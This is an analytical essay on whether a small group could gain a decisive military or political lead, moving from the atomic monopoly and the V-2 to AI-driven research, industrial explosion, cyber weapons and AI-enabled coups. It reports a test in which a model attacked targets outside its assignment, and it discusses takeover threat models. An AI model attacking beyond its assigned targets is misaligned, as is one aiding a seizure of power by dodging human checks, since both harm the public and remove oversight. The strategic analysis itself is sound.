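Bostrom thought the winning AI project might be quite small, because a few people could add the last ideas to a large body of published work. He added that very few people might control even a project with thousands of staff. Governments that expected an intelligence explosion would want to monitor such projects or take them over. Officials could easily monitor a very large project, but they might miss a small one whose founders had kept it secret from the start.

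Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a guest section of Grace's summary. He argued that a small group with a new technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. It also tends to sell or lease the technology, because it earns more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. Its work would then be equivalent to $10 trillion a year, still only about an eighth of world output at the time. One reader objected that a group could aim for control of the world's armies, which is a smaller target. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold rise, to $1 trillion, would still leave the group smaller than the world's militaries.

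Bostrom and Christiano agree that a very sudden jump in ability could be decisive but differ mainly on how likely one is. No weapon has yet provided a clear test of whether such a jump would be decisive, though the atomic bomb came closest.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States began its nuclear monopoly with very few bombs. The Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993) gives the official count, and Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives a higher one.

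| Year | Official count | Gartner's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The official figures are probably more reliable, because they come from the department that inherited the weapons programme. By either count, the United States had too few bombs for a long war in the first two years. In September 1945, military planners set a minimum of 123 bombs and an ideal of 466. By the official count, the stockpile passed the minimum only in 1949, the year the monopoly ended.

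For much of this time the bombs were also hard to use. The United States had mobilised half a million people for the Manhattan Project, but it was now short of weapons, aircraft and trained crews. The scientists who had assembled the wartime bombs were going back to civilian jobs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). In early 1947 the government probably had parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. Assembling one took 39 people about two days, and in mid-1948 only about 30 bombers could carry one.

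Very few Americans knew this. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law on atomic energy. He complained that only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The secrecy mainly hid how weak the arsenal was, whereas secrecy usually protects a strong weapon until its first use.

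In May 1949 a committee of senior officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. They did not expect it to force a Soviet surrender by itself, or to stop Soviet troops from advancing into Western Europe. The armed services were then fighting over the bomber budget, so officers on each side had a motive to skew the estimate. Still, the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

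The two bombs dropped in August 1945 helped end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war the same week contributed. The bomb may also have made American leaders more willing to cut their armed forces, which shrank by about 85 per cent by 1947. But the monopoly did not persuade the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of June 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority. It also did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of West Berlin that June. The United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. Fear of the bomb may have kept Stalin from attacking the aircraft that supplied the city, though this is hard to prove.

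Once the United States had used the bomb, every rival also knew that it worked. After Hiroshima, Stalin told his scientists that "the equilibrium has been destroyed" and demanded a Soviet bomb in the shortest possible time. They tested one on 29 August 1949, almost four years before the mid-1953 date that CIA analysts had thought most likely.

The United States had few bombs in the first years of its nuclear monopoly, so it is doubtful that even a more ruthless government could have dominated the world then by attacking early and often, as some people think. By the time it had enough, the Soviet Union had the bomb too. Bostrom suggests that human leaders may also hesitate to gamble everything on a bid for total control. Grace adds that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have struggled to.

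### The V-2

Germany had many more copies of its V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, than the United States had of its new weapon, but each V-2 was far less powerful. Wernher von Braun began developing rockets for the German army in 1932 with a few assistants. By the V-2's first successful flight in October 1942, the army was employing thousands of people on the project. Germany first used the missile in combat in September 1944, against Paris and London, and launched about 3,000 in all, mostly at London and Antwerp.

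Germany met several conditions for a decisive lead with the V-2. The Allies had no comparable missile and could not shoot a V-2 down in flight. Germany also had trained launch crews and a factory that made hundreds of missiles a month. But each missile carried only about a tonne of explosive some 200 miles and often missed by several miles. All 3,000 warheads came to about 3,000 tonnes, while British bombers dropped nearly 9,000 tons on Duisburg within two days in October 1944.

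The programme cost roughly $500 million at the time, about a quarter as much as the Manhattan Project. The V-2 killed some 5,000 people, fewer than two per launch. The SS forced concentration camp prisoners to build it, and at least 10,000 of them died. The attacks frightened civilians and drew some Allied bombers away from other targets, but they did not slow the Allied advance, which eventually pushed the launch crews out of range.

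Germany's enemies gained more from the V-2 than Germany did. The United States and the Soviet Union both took missiles, documents and engineers, and by 1960 each had missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead between continents. A missile that missed by miles was far more useful once its warhead could destroy a city. Von Braun's team had built the missile, but Germany had no nuclear warhead to put on it.

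People have made similar mistakes about newer weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* describes how officials and contractors hailed electromagnetic rail guns as revolutionary before the US Navy cancelled its programme in 2021, after 15 years and about $500 million. Hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, have been used in combat, but Ukraine intercepted many of Russia's, and the rest did not do much more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles. The article endorses Amara's law, which says that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The V-2 fits this pattern well, and a small team rarely has enough money to keep going until the long-run effects arrive.

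### Whether rivals can copy complex weapons

The Soviet Union matched the atomic bomb in four years. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that such imitation is now much harder because weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

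A country that wants to copy such a weapon needs what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, factories, skilled workers and past experience that let it use somebody else's ideas. A century ago, ordinary industry supplied much of this. Skills from making sewing machines and bicycles helped companies make cars, and in the First World War carmakers could quickly switch to aircraft engines. Weapons makers now need equipment that civilian firms have no use for. During the Cold War, Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them.

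The knowledge has also spread across more people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth fighter, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35. A spy or defector can pass on only a small part of what a team of thousands knows.

Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts to copy a leading weapon. When Britain commissioned the battleship HMS Dreadnought in 1906, Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships, and its navy had neglected the turbines and long-range guns that Dreadnought used. Germany still had comparable ships within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets were about equally accurate. British ships scored 117 hits, or 2.45 per cent of their shots, and German ships scored 83, or 2.3 per cent. But Germany did not win control of the sea. Britain had 28 modern battleships at Jutland against Germany's 16, and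 by Lanchester's formula each German ship would have had to be about three times as effective as a British one to make up the difference.

China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter took much longer. Hackers took some 50 terabytes of data that included designs for US stealth aircraft, and China obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999. China could also learn from Russian engineers and foreign companies. The F-22 entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, after about 20 years of work. The J-20 still had weak engines, although China had spent some $22 billion on developing engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015.

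Gilli and Gilli concluded that copying had saved China little time or money. Their evidence on money is weaker than they suggest. They cited estimates of $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, and called this a saving of 14 to 20 per cent, but the figures imply 16 to 30 per cent. The J-20 and the F-22 each took about 20 years, but American engineers started with far more experience than the Chinese, who had mostly built Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Without foreign help, China might have taken much longer.

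The political scientist Robert Farley made a different objection in The Diplomat. He argued that the two cases are not alike because Dreadnought mostly combined existing technologies, while stealth required new research. He thought guided bombs and missiles would be a better modern comparison, and China has mastered those more successfully than stealth. He added that many states could build cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and even nuclear weapons if they chose to, and that laws and treaties restrain them, as does technical difficulty.

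The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* gives part of the Gillis' answer. They point out that stealth spread very slowly even though a Soviet physicist published the science behind it in 1962. They also argue that second-best technology is worth little in a contest between stealth aircraft and radar, because a few loose fasteners can make an aircraft detectable. This defends their argument about stealth fighters well, but it does not answer Farley's point about missiles, which a rival may use to destroy those fighters on the ground.

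The article had also quoted Michael Horowitz, who studies how military innovations spread, and presented him as believing that specific technologies were easy to copy. He and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal, which printed their reply and the Gillis' response together as *Correspondence* (2019). Such disputes are partly about what counts as catching up. China can have an aircraft good enough for a war near its own coast even if it is not an exact copy of the F-22.

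Events since 2019 have made that distinction more important. Outside estimates put the J-20 fleet above 200 by 2025, while the US Air Force took only 187 F-22s into service before production ended. China's second stealth fighter, the J-35, took off from the country's newest aircraft carrier in September 2025. According to the headline of a June 2026 article in 19FortyFive, a defence website, China is building so many stealth fighters that they need not be better than the American ones. By Lanchester's formula, a force with twice as many aircraft can match one whose aircraft are four times as effective, provided it can bring them all to the same fight.

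Experts disagree about how good the Chinese aircraft are. The National Interest's *China's J-20 Fighter Is Now a 'Clear Threat' to the F-22 Raptor* (2024) claims that the J-20 rivals the F-22. A 19FortyFive article acknowledges that a new engine has improved the J-20 but says it is easier to detect from the sides and rear. According to Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), a US Air Force analyst argued in June 2026 that China puts too much faith in stealth technology itself, while American success came from combining stealth with the rest of an air campaign. He may be right, but he works for a rival air force, and neither air force has fought the other's stealth fighters.

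The F-22's lead over the J-20 lasted 12 years, three times as long as the atomic monopoly, but it didn't let the United States dictate to China. China has nuclear weapons and many missiles, so an advantage in air combat alone could not be decisive. The Gillis are probably right that complexity makes a lead last longer, but a long lead in one kind of weapon may matter less than a short lead in a much more powerful one.

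### Why complexity works against a small team

The argument about complexity favours established weapons makers over newcomers. If China struggled to match the F-22 with stolen designs and billions of dollars, a few hundred people would struggle even more. Gilli and Gilli note that experienced contractors find it hard to move between fields, since a company that integrates aircraft may not understand warships. Some of the hardest jobs in submarine design require a doctorate and at least ten years of experience.

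A small team can avoid this by choosing a simple weapon, but then rivals can copy or counter it quickly. Drone makers in Ukraine often have only weeks or months before Russian jammers adapt. The team therefore has a good chance of being first only with weapons that give a short lead. It might escape this problem with a design that is hard to discover but easy to make, but it would have to keep the design secret, and the first use might reveal enough for others to work out the rest.

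A small group inside a large organisation is in a better position. The 50 engineers who designed the F-117 gained a lead that lasted decades, but they worked for Lockheed, and the US Air Force paid for the aircraft and flew them. The lead belonged to the United States, and the engineers could not have used it against their own government.

### Why inventors often fail to benefit

The first country to build a weapon may not be the first to use it well. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS Argus, in September 1918. But the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft for most of the next 20 years, and many admirals saw carriers mainly as scouts for their battleships. In December 1941 Japan sent six carriers to attack Pearl Harbor, while British carriers still flew biplanes as torpedo bombers.

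Horowitz explains such cases with his adoption-capacity theory, from *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons are very expensive but require relatively little reorganisation, so rich states can adopt them. Carrier warfare is expensive and also requires new training, tactics and promotion paths. Suicide bombing is cheap, but many older armed groups, including the Provisional IRA, never adopted it because it did not suit how they worked.

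According to Horowitz, organisations change more easily if they are young, spend money on experiments, and define their purpose broadly. An inventor who is already successful with older methods may therefore lose to a newcomer who has less to give up. This favours small teams, which are usually young and willing to experiment, but the army that fights with the weapon is the organisation that has to change, and a new company normally sells to an old army. If the army buys 1,000 drones and attaches them to its existing units without changing its tactics, much of the company's lead will disappear.

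Critics of the theory include Gilli and Gilli, who tested it on suicide bombing and argued with Horowitz about the results in an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF. They disagreed about whether the size of an organisation should count in such a test. Horowitz had called counting size inappropriate and said his theory gave no reason to expect it to matter. The disagreement shows a practical weakness in the theory, because unless researchers agree in advance which features make an organisation adaptable, they can usually find some that explain a success afterwards. The theory is most useful as a warning that an organisation can possess a weapon years before it can use it effectively.

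### What a private group lacks

A state can give its weapons makers land, legal permission, soldiers and protection. A private group has to get these from a state or do without them. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear weapons under a government commission, so no American company could legally build its own arsenal. A group making less dangerous weapons still needs licences for explosives, exports and test flights, and a government can refuse any of these even if it can't match the group's technology.

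The West German company OTRAG had private money and its own rocket design, but it also needed a place to test and could not keep one. Its founder, Lutz Kayser, wanted to launch satellites on cheap rockets, and in the mid-1970s he leased a huge test range in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Test launches began there in 1977. The Soviet Union and some of Zaire's neighbours accused the company of developing missiles, and in 1979 Zaire ended the arrangement. OTRAG moved to Libya but never put a satellite into orbit.

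A group that looks dangerous may also need physical protection. Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, ran a small company that designed artillery, and in the late 1980s he worked on an enormous gun for Iraq. He was shot dead outside his Brussels flat in March 1990, and the killer was never found. Weeks later, British customs officers seized sections of the gun's barrel that English steel companies had made. Even a state customer could not protect Bull or his suppliers abroad. A state's own plants may not be safe either. In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor near Baghdad.

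Secrecy gives a group some protection, but it is harder to keep as the group grows. A team can hide a design on paper, but to threaten a state it has to build weapons, train people and eventually reveal what it can do. Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's. Much would depend on how quickly officials understood the danger and whether the group had allies in government.

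The law protects companies against hasty seizure. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took control of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he could not do this without authority from Congress, and the owners got their mills back. So a government with a cooperative legislature could do much more, especially against a company that had threatened it.

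Private groups have conquered states before. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred men, against the wishes of the Spanish governor who had sent him, and within about two years he had helped to destroy the Aztec empire. One of Grace's readers called this a decisive strategic advantage. Others replied that tens of thousands of local allies had fought beside him and that European diseases had killed many of his opponents. Kokotajlo answered that an AI system could find human allies too. This is a fair point, so a small group might not need to supply all the soldiers itself. But it would have to persuade its allies to keep obeying it after the victory, and better weapons only partly solve that political problem.

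The English East India Company's private army made it one of the strongest military powers in Asia, but it still depended on the state's permission. By the early nineteenth century it had about 260,000 soldiers in India and governed large territories under a charter from the British Crown. After a rebellion in 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's lands and troops to the Crown.

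## Whether AI lets a small group do the work of many

The East India Company and the Manhattan Project each needed hundreds of thousands of people. A group that could give most of that work to AI systems would need far fewer. Some people who study advanced AI think a small team with the best AI could overtake every army, while others expect factories, test ranges and rivals to limit it as they limit everyone else.

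### Hanson and Yudkowsky on small teams

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one small project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

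The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked text. He foresaw how computers would develop well before most people did, and he led a skilled team that worked on improving its own tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

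Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because the product of AI research can do AI research. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers but didn't change their brains. If an AI system improved its own design, each improvement could help it find the next, so one key innovation might let a small project leap ahead. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to *k* more, and *k* is below 1, one improvement produces a total of 1/(1 − *k*), counting itself, which is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. Once *k* reaches 1, the total keeps growing until some resource runs out. On this view, a project slightly ahead of its rivals could reach that threshold first and leave them far behind.

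Hanson also listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead. The lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when one win makes the next more likely, and smaller when competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added how quickly a competitor can use its output as input. By these criteria, a weapon like the F-35 should give its maker only a modest lead, since its quality depends on many small choices and Lockheed Martin needs parts from hundreds of other companies. AI software might give a larger lead, though AI companies also depend on a few makers of advanced chips.

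Hanson was blunter in his 2016 book *Age of Em*, comparing the idea of one small AI team taking over the world to "a super-villain comic book plot" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He gave 15 reasons for doubt. For example, he argued that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that the overall architecture of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the works Hanson cited did not support his claims as strongly as he implied.

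Later events support parts of both views. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's leading language models. Hanson probably underrated what one idea from a small team could do. But the researchers published their idea, rivals adopted it, and companies then spent billions of dollars on chips to exploit it. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on AI, replied to Muehlhauser that money and talent had poured into aviation once the Wright brothers showed Paris that their aircraft worked, and that he expected the same for AI. If he is right, a small team with a breakthrough will soon have large competitors or become large itself.

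### Davidson's 90-year lead

In *Accelerating tech progress + slow military procurement → cheap decisive strategic advantage*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute in Oxford, supposes that AI makes technology advance 30 times as fast as in recent history. An army that takes three years to buy new technology would then have equipment 3 × 30 = 90 years out of date at the earlier pace of progress, a figure Davidson rounds to 100. He suggests that a private company or a clique inside the government could therefore spend $10 billion and defeat a military that spends $1 trillion a year, 100 times as much.

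Los Alamos researchers Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that defence planning has relied on weapons programmes keeping pace with science. They expect AI to speed up science while weapons programmes stay slow. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes a decade.

Davidson's figure of 90 years leaves out the time the group itself needs to turn an invention into working weapons. Suppose technology advances *v* times as fast as before, and the army takes *a* years to field an invention while the group takes *g* years. The group's lead is then equal to *v*(*a* − *g*) years of progress at the old pace.

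| Army's delay | Group's delay | Group's lead if technology moves 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | None | 90 years |
| 3 years | 1 year | 60 years |
| 3 years | 2.5 years | 15 years |
| 8 months | 6 months | 5 years |

The eight months in the last row is the time the Pentagon took to get the LUCAS drone from a courtyard display into combat. A large military can sometimes move quickly, at least with a simple weapon that already works. A major programme may take 12 years, which would put the military 360 years behind by the same formula. That result is hard to take literally, because an F-35 keeps its capabilities when somebody else invents something better.

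The comparison of $10 billion with $1 trillion also leaves out the weapons the military bought in earlier decades, since the $1 trillion is only one year's spending. The $10 billion is less than the first development contract for the Sentinel missile. If both sides paid the same for each weapon, the group could buy a hundredth as many. To match the military under Lanchester's formula for open battle, each of the group's weapons would have to be 100² = 10,000 times as effective as one of the military's, or 100 times if the fighting broke up into duels.

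Ninety years of progress can produce gaps of that size in some fields. No air force of 1936 could have found or caught a modern stealth bomber at night. But old weapons remain dangerous. A 1936 rifle can still kill, and an atomic bomb of 1945 design could still destroy a city. To coerce a nuclear state, the group would have to disable that state's nuclear weapons or convince its leaders not to use them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) therefore distinguishes a lead that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly" that overturns it. A government would find nuclear weapons less useful against a group based in its own cities, so Davidson's scenario is somewhat more plausible for a domestic seizure of power than for world conquest.

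The group also needs computers to run the AI, electricity for them, workshops or a factory, materials, a test site, and people or machines to operate the finished weapons. Having AI do most of the work would help the group keep this secret, because few employees could report it. But suppliers would still see its orders, and officials would see its requests for power, land and licences. Foreign intelligence agencies could photograph its buildings and might detect its tests. The rocket company OTRAG lost its range in Zaire because of suspicion alone.

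Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that bids for dominance through AI, with methods ranging from cyberattacks on its computers to physical strikes on its data centres. They think this threat already deters the leading powers, much as the fear of nuclear retaliation does. But the threat works only if rivals notice the project in time and can tell it from an ordinary commercial data centre. A foreign government might also hesitate to bomb a company in a nuclear-armed country. Their argument is mainly about competition between states, so it applies less well to a clique that already controls part of its own government.

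The last assumption is that the military stays slow while everything around it speeds up. Davidson recommends changing this, probably by automating procurement. His alternatives are to delay rapid technological progress until procurement is fast and safe, and to watch more closely for secret weapons projects. He admits that automating procurement will seem odd to people who worry about AI safety, since many of them want to keep AI out of the military for longer. Faster procurement would also leave less time to find faults, and a fault in software that controls weapons could be worse than a delay.

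### What AI does to a 12-year programme

Davidson's 30-fold acceleration would have to apply to weapons, not just to ideas for them. Suppose AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s* and leaves the rest unchanged. Then

new time / old time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*.

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can get. Large American weapons programmes take roughly 12 years, according to GAO. If 40 per cent of that time goes on design, software and paperwork, and AI can do this work ten times as fast as people, a programme would take 7.7 years (12 × (0.6 + 0.4/10)). If AI did the same work instantly, the programme would still take 7.2 years, only about six months less.

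| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Time if AI is 10 times as fast | Time if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 60% | 5.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 80% | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 95% | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |

To finish the whole programme 30 times as fast, in about five months, AI would have to do at least 29/30 of the work (nearly 97 per cent), even if it did that work instantly. Davidson's argument therefore depends on automating factories and tests as well as research. The 40 per cent is only an assumption, and the formula treats the work as one task after another. If the design and the factory are prepared at the same time, finishing the design early does not bring the end date forward unless the factory is ready early too.

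Simulation can raise the share by replacing some physical tests. Generous and colleagues cite an AI weather model that reportedly runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional methods. At the usual rate of improvement in computers, that gain would have taken until 2045. Weapons designers use simulations of similar complexity. But engineers need measurements from real flights to check a simulation, and it can only reproduce effects that somebody has included. A simulation of the AMRAAM missile without the F-15 would have missed the airflow from the aircraft, which cracked the missile's fins.

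Robots could speed up the building of prototypes and factories, partly because they can work through the night. If they did another 30 per cent of the work three times as fast, the 12 years would fall to 12 × (0.3 + 0.4/10 + 0.3/3), or about 5.3 years. The total should also include the months needed to build and install the robots.

Choosing a simpler weapon may be the easiest way to save time, because it removes slow work instead of speeding it up. In the first example, 7.2 years of the work could not be sped up with AI. If a simpler design halved that, the programme would take 3.6 + 0.5 = 4.1 years. A small team can choose a simpler design without AI, as the makers of the Sidewinder did, but AI may widen the range of weapons that count as simple.

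AI can also change how a team searches for ideas. Generous and colleagues imagine six experts looking for a better way to factor large numbers, which would help to break codes. They estimate that pursuing one promising long shot would cost perhaps $1 million. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents, so it is worth making even if it has only about one three-millionth of the experts' chance of success. The method depends on quick, inexpensive checks. A computer can check two factors in a moment by multiplying them, but checking that a missile is reliable takes many flights.

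### Evidence from 2026 on AI and research speed

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has published some of the most direct evidence about its own research. In June 2026 it said Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

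The formula helps to reconcile these results. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and did not help with the rest, the work would take 74 per cent as long, and the pace would rise by about 35 per cent. Doubling the pace would require saving half the time. The calculation is rough because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, and a share of the work may not equal the same share of the time. Anthropic also acknowledged that its own models made the ratings. Even so, the share of work Claude leads rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months, so the lack of a doubling so far is weak evidence about 2027.

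Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap among software developers, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases 1.3 times as frequent, the formula gives *p* ≈ 0.36, as though coding made up a little over a third of the work of releasing software. This estimate is crude because 180 per cent is the top of a range, but people evidently still had a great deal to do after writing the code, and weapons involve more of that later work than apps do.

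A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of experience in laboratory work. They assigned 153 novices either to use AI models from mid-2025 or to use the internet without them. Of the novices with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the full set of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put its success rate on a typical task at 1.4 times that of the other group, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it could not rule out a fairly large one. The models are also more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at spotting beginners' mistakes.

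In some sciences, AI has already saved decades of work. Generous and colleagues note that the accuracy of predictions for the hardest proteins rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that rate, predictions would not have reached until the 2070s the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. Another AI project predicted nearly 400,000 new stable materials, equivalent to 160 years of discoveries at the previous rate of about 2,500 a year. However, somebody still has to make each predicted material, find out whether it is useful, and learn to produce it in quantity.

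As of November 2025, these researchers saw no sign that AI let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society or the nation, but they warned that this might reflect only the state of the technology at the time. They also knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, though a country that had made one would probably keep it secret.

### Factories that build factories

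If research is no longer the bottleneck, the next limit is how quickly a group can make things. Some researchers expect AI to remove this limit too, by running robots that build more robots. Forethought calls the result an industrial explosion. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then run machines that can reproduce themselves, and finally control manufacturing at the atomic scale. A group in the first phase would need many workers to carry out the AI's instructions, so it would not be small.

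Estimates of how fast AI and robots could expand physical output vary widely. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the US government's tables of what each industry buys from the others. It concludes that output would double roughly every year if AI and robots did all the work, rather than every few decades as now. Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth* also gives about a year, even under heavy regulation, but it relies on the same kind of tables, so it adds little independent support. Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling every week.

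A group that starts with a hundredth of a state's industrial capacity needs about 6.6 doublings to catch up (2^6.6 ≈ 100). That takes more than six and a half years if its capacity doubles every year, which is long enough for any government to notice, but less than seven weeks if it doubles every week. Both estimates hold only if the state's own capacity doesn't grow, although the state could use the same machines and would start with a hundred times as many factories.

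*The Industrial Explosion*, an earlier Forethought article, estimates that as manufacturers learn from experience, the growth rate of the robot population will double after the number of robots has doubled between one and five times. One reader thought that a superintelligent AI might learn faster from each round of production, which would speed up growth. Another argued that a self-copying factory running on solar panels would grow more slowly than the article suggests, because making the panels takes energy. If a panel needs a year to produce as much energy as went into making it, and the factory puts all its energy into new panels, their number cannot double in less than about eight months (12 × ln 2 ≈ 8.3). The limit would be lower if panels produced that much energy sooner, and a factory with another source of power could avoid it.

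*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very rapid growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concluded that nobody should be highly confident of such growth, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks might slow it. Those two obstacles are especially serious for a group that wants to stay hidden. A company whose factories doubled every few months would need more land, power and raw materials each time, and would soon be one of the most conspicuous organisations in the country. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in such growth, presumably because they can overrule local objections more easily. If so, rapid growth favours states over private groups.

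### Cyber weapons need no factory

Software used to break into or damage other computers is the strongest exception to all this. A group can copy such a program at almost no cost, send it anywhere in seconds, and test it on copies of the target's software without a test range or a launch aircraft. AI can speed up nearly all the work, so *p* may be close to 1. A handful of people with a capable AI system could therefore do work that once took a large team of experts.

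In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that AI systems were improving at its cyber tasks faster than the earlier trend. In September it published tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 per cent of the simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an older OpenAI model. Such a model can do a lot for a small group, but the group can't be sure it will attack only what it is told to. These results come from simulations, and a real network with people defending it may be harder to attack.

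*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* predicts that other companies, and eventually makers of freely available models, will before long match the strong hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A smaller group could then cause serious political disruption, because people with less expertise could attack important digital systems more quickly. Such a group would not need overwhelming force if it could disrupt the right systems at the right moment.

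Defenders can use the same tools. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Defenders also have their own source code, know their own networks, and can lawfully buy as much computing power as they can afford. One patch from a software maker can protect millions of machines, but getting everyone to install it is difficult. If defenders get a model six months before attackers have one as good, an organisation that installs patches within three months is safe from attacks on the weaknesses the model found, while a hospital or waterworks that takes nine months is exposed for three.

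A successful cyberattack also falls well short of a decisive lead. It may stop working once the target repairs the flaw it exploits, and its maker often cannot predict how much damage it will do. In February 2022 Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems as its invasion of Ukraine began, but Ukraine kept fighting. Soldiers can switch to other radios, and engineers can restart a power station by hand. An attack that shut down much of a country for weeks would be a disaster, and a group might use the threat of one for blackmail. But to govern the country, the group would still need people or machines to hold buildings and enforce orders.

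### A few people in control of a great deal

The leading AI companies have thousands of employees, compared with about 1.3 million people on active duty in the US armed forces, but they control enormous numbers of computers. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Davidson said that the computers used to develop a future system might run hundreds of millions of copies of it. If each copy were as capable as a leading human expert, a company head who secretly diverted 1 per cent of the computers would have the equivalent of at least a million experts working on a plan to take power. No existing system is known to do this, and somebody would still have to carry out the plan.

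Davidson described three ways in which a few people might use AI to take over a country. They might build their own armed forces and economic strength, which he calls "self-built hard power", or take control of the existing military in a coup. An elected leader might also gradually remove the checks on his own power. Only the first way requires a group to make weapons faster or better than large contractors can. In a coup, the group would only need to command weapons that contractors have already built.

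Davidson counts more than 200 successful coups in the second half of the twentieth century, though few were in mature democracies. Coups are hard partly because even a dictator depends on other people to collect taxes and carry guns, and those people can refuse. AI could weaken that restraint if it took over their jobs and obeyed one person. It could also weaken a similar restraint inside AI companies, where hundreds of people now work on each major model and some of them might notice and report a colleague who tampered with it. If AI systems did that work, one person could direct it without anyone objecting.

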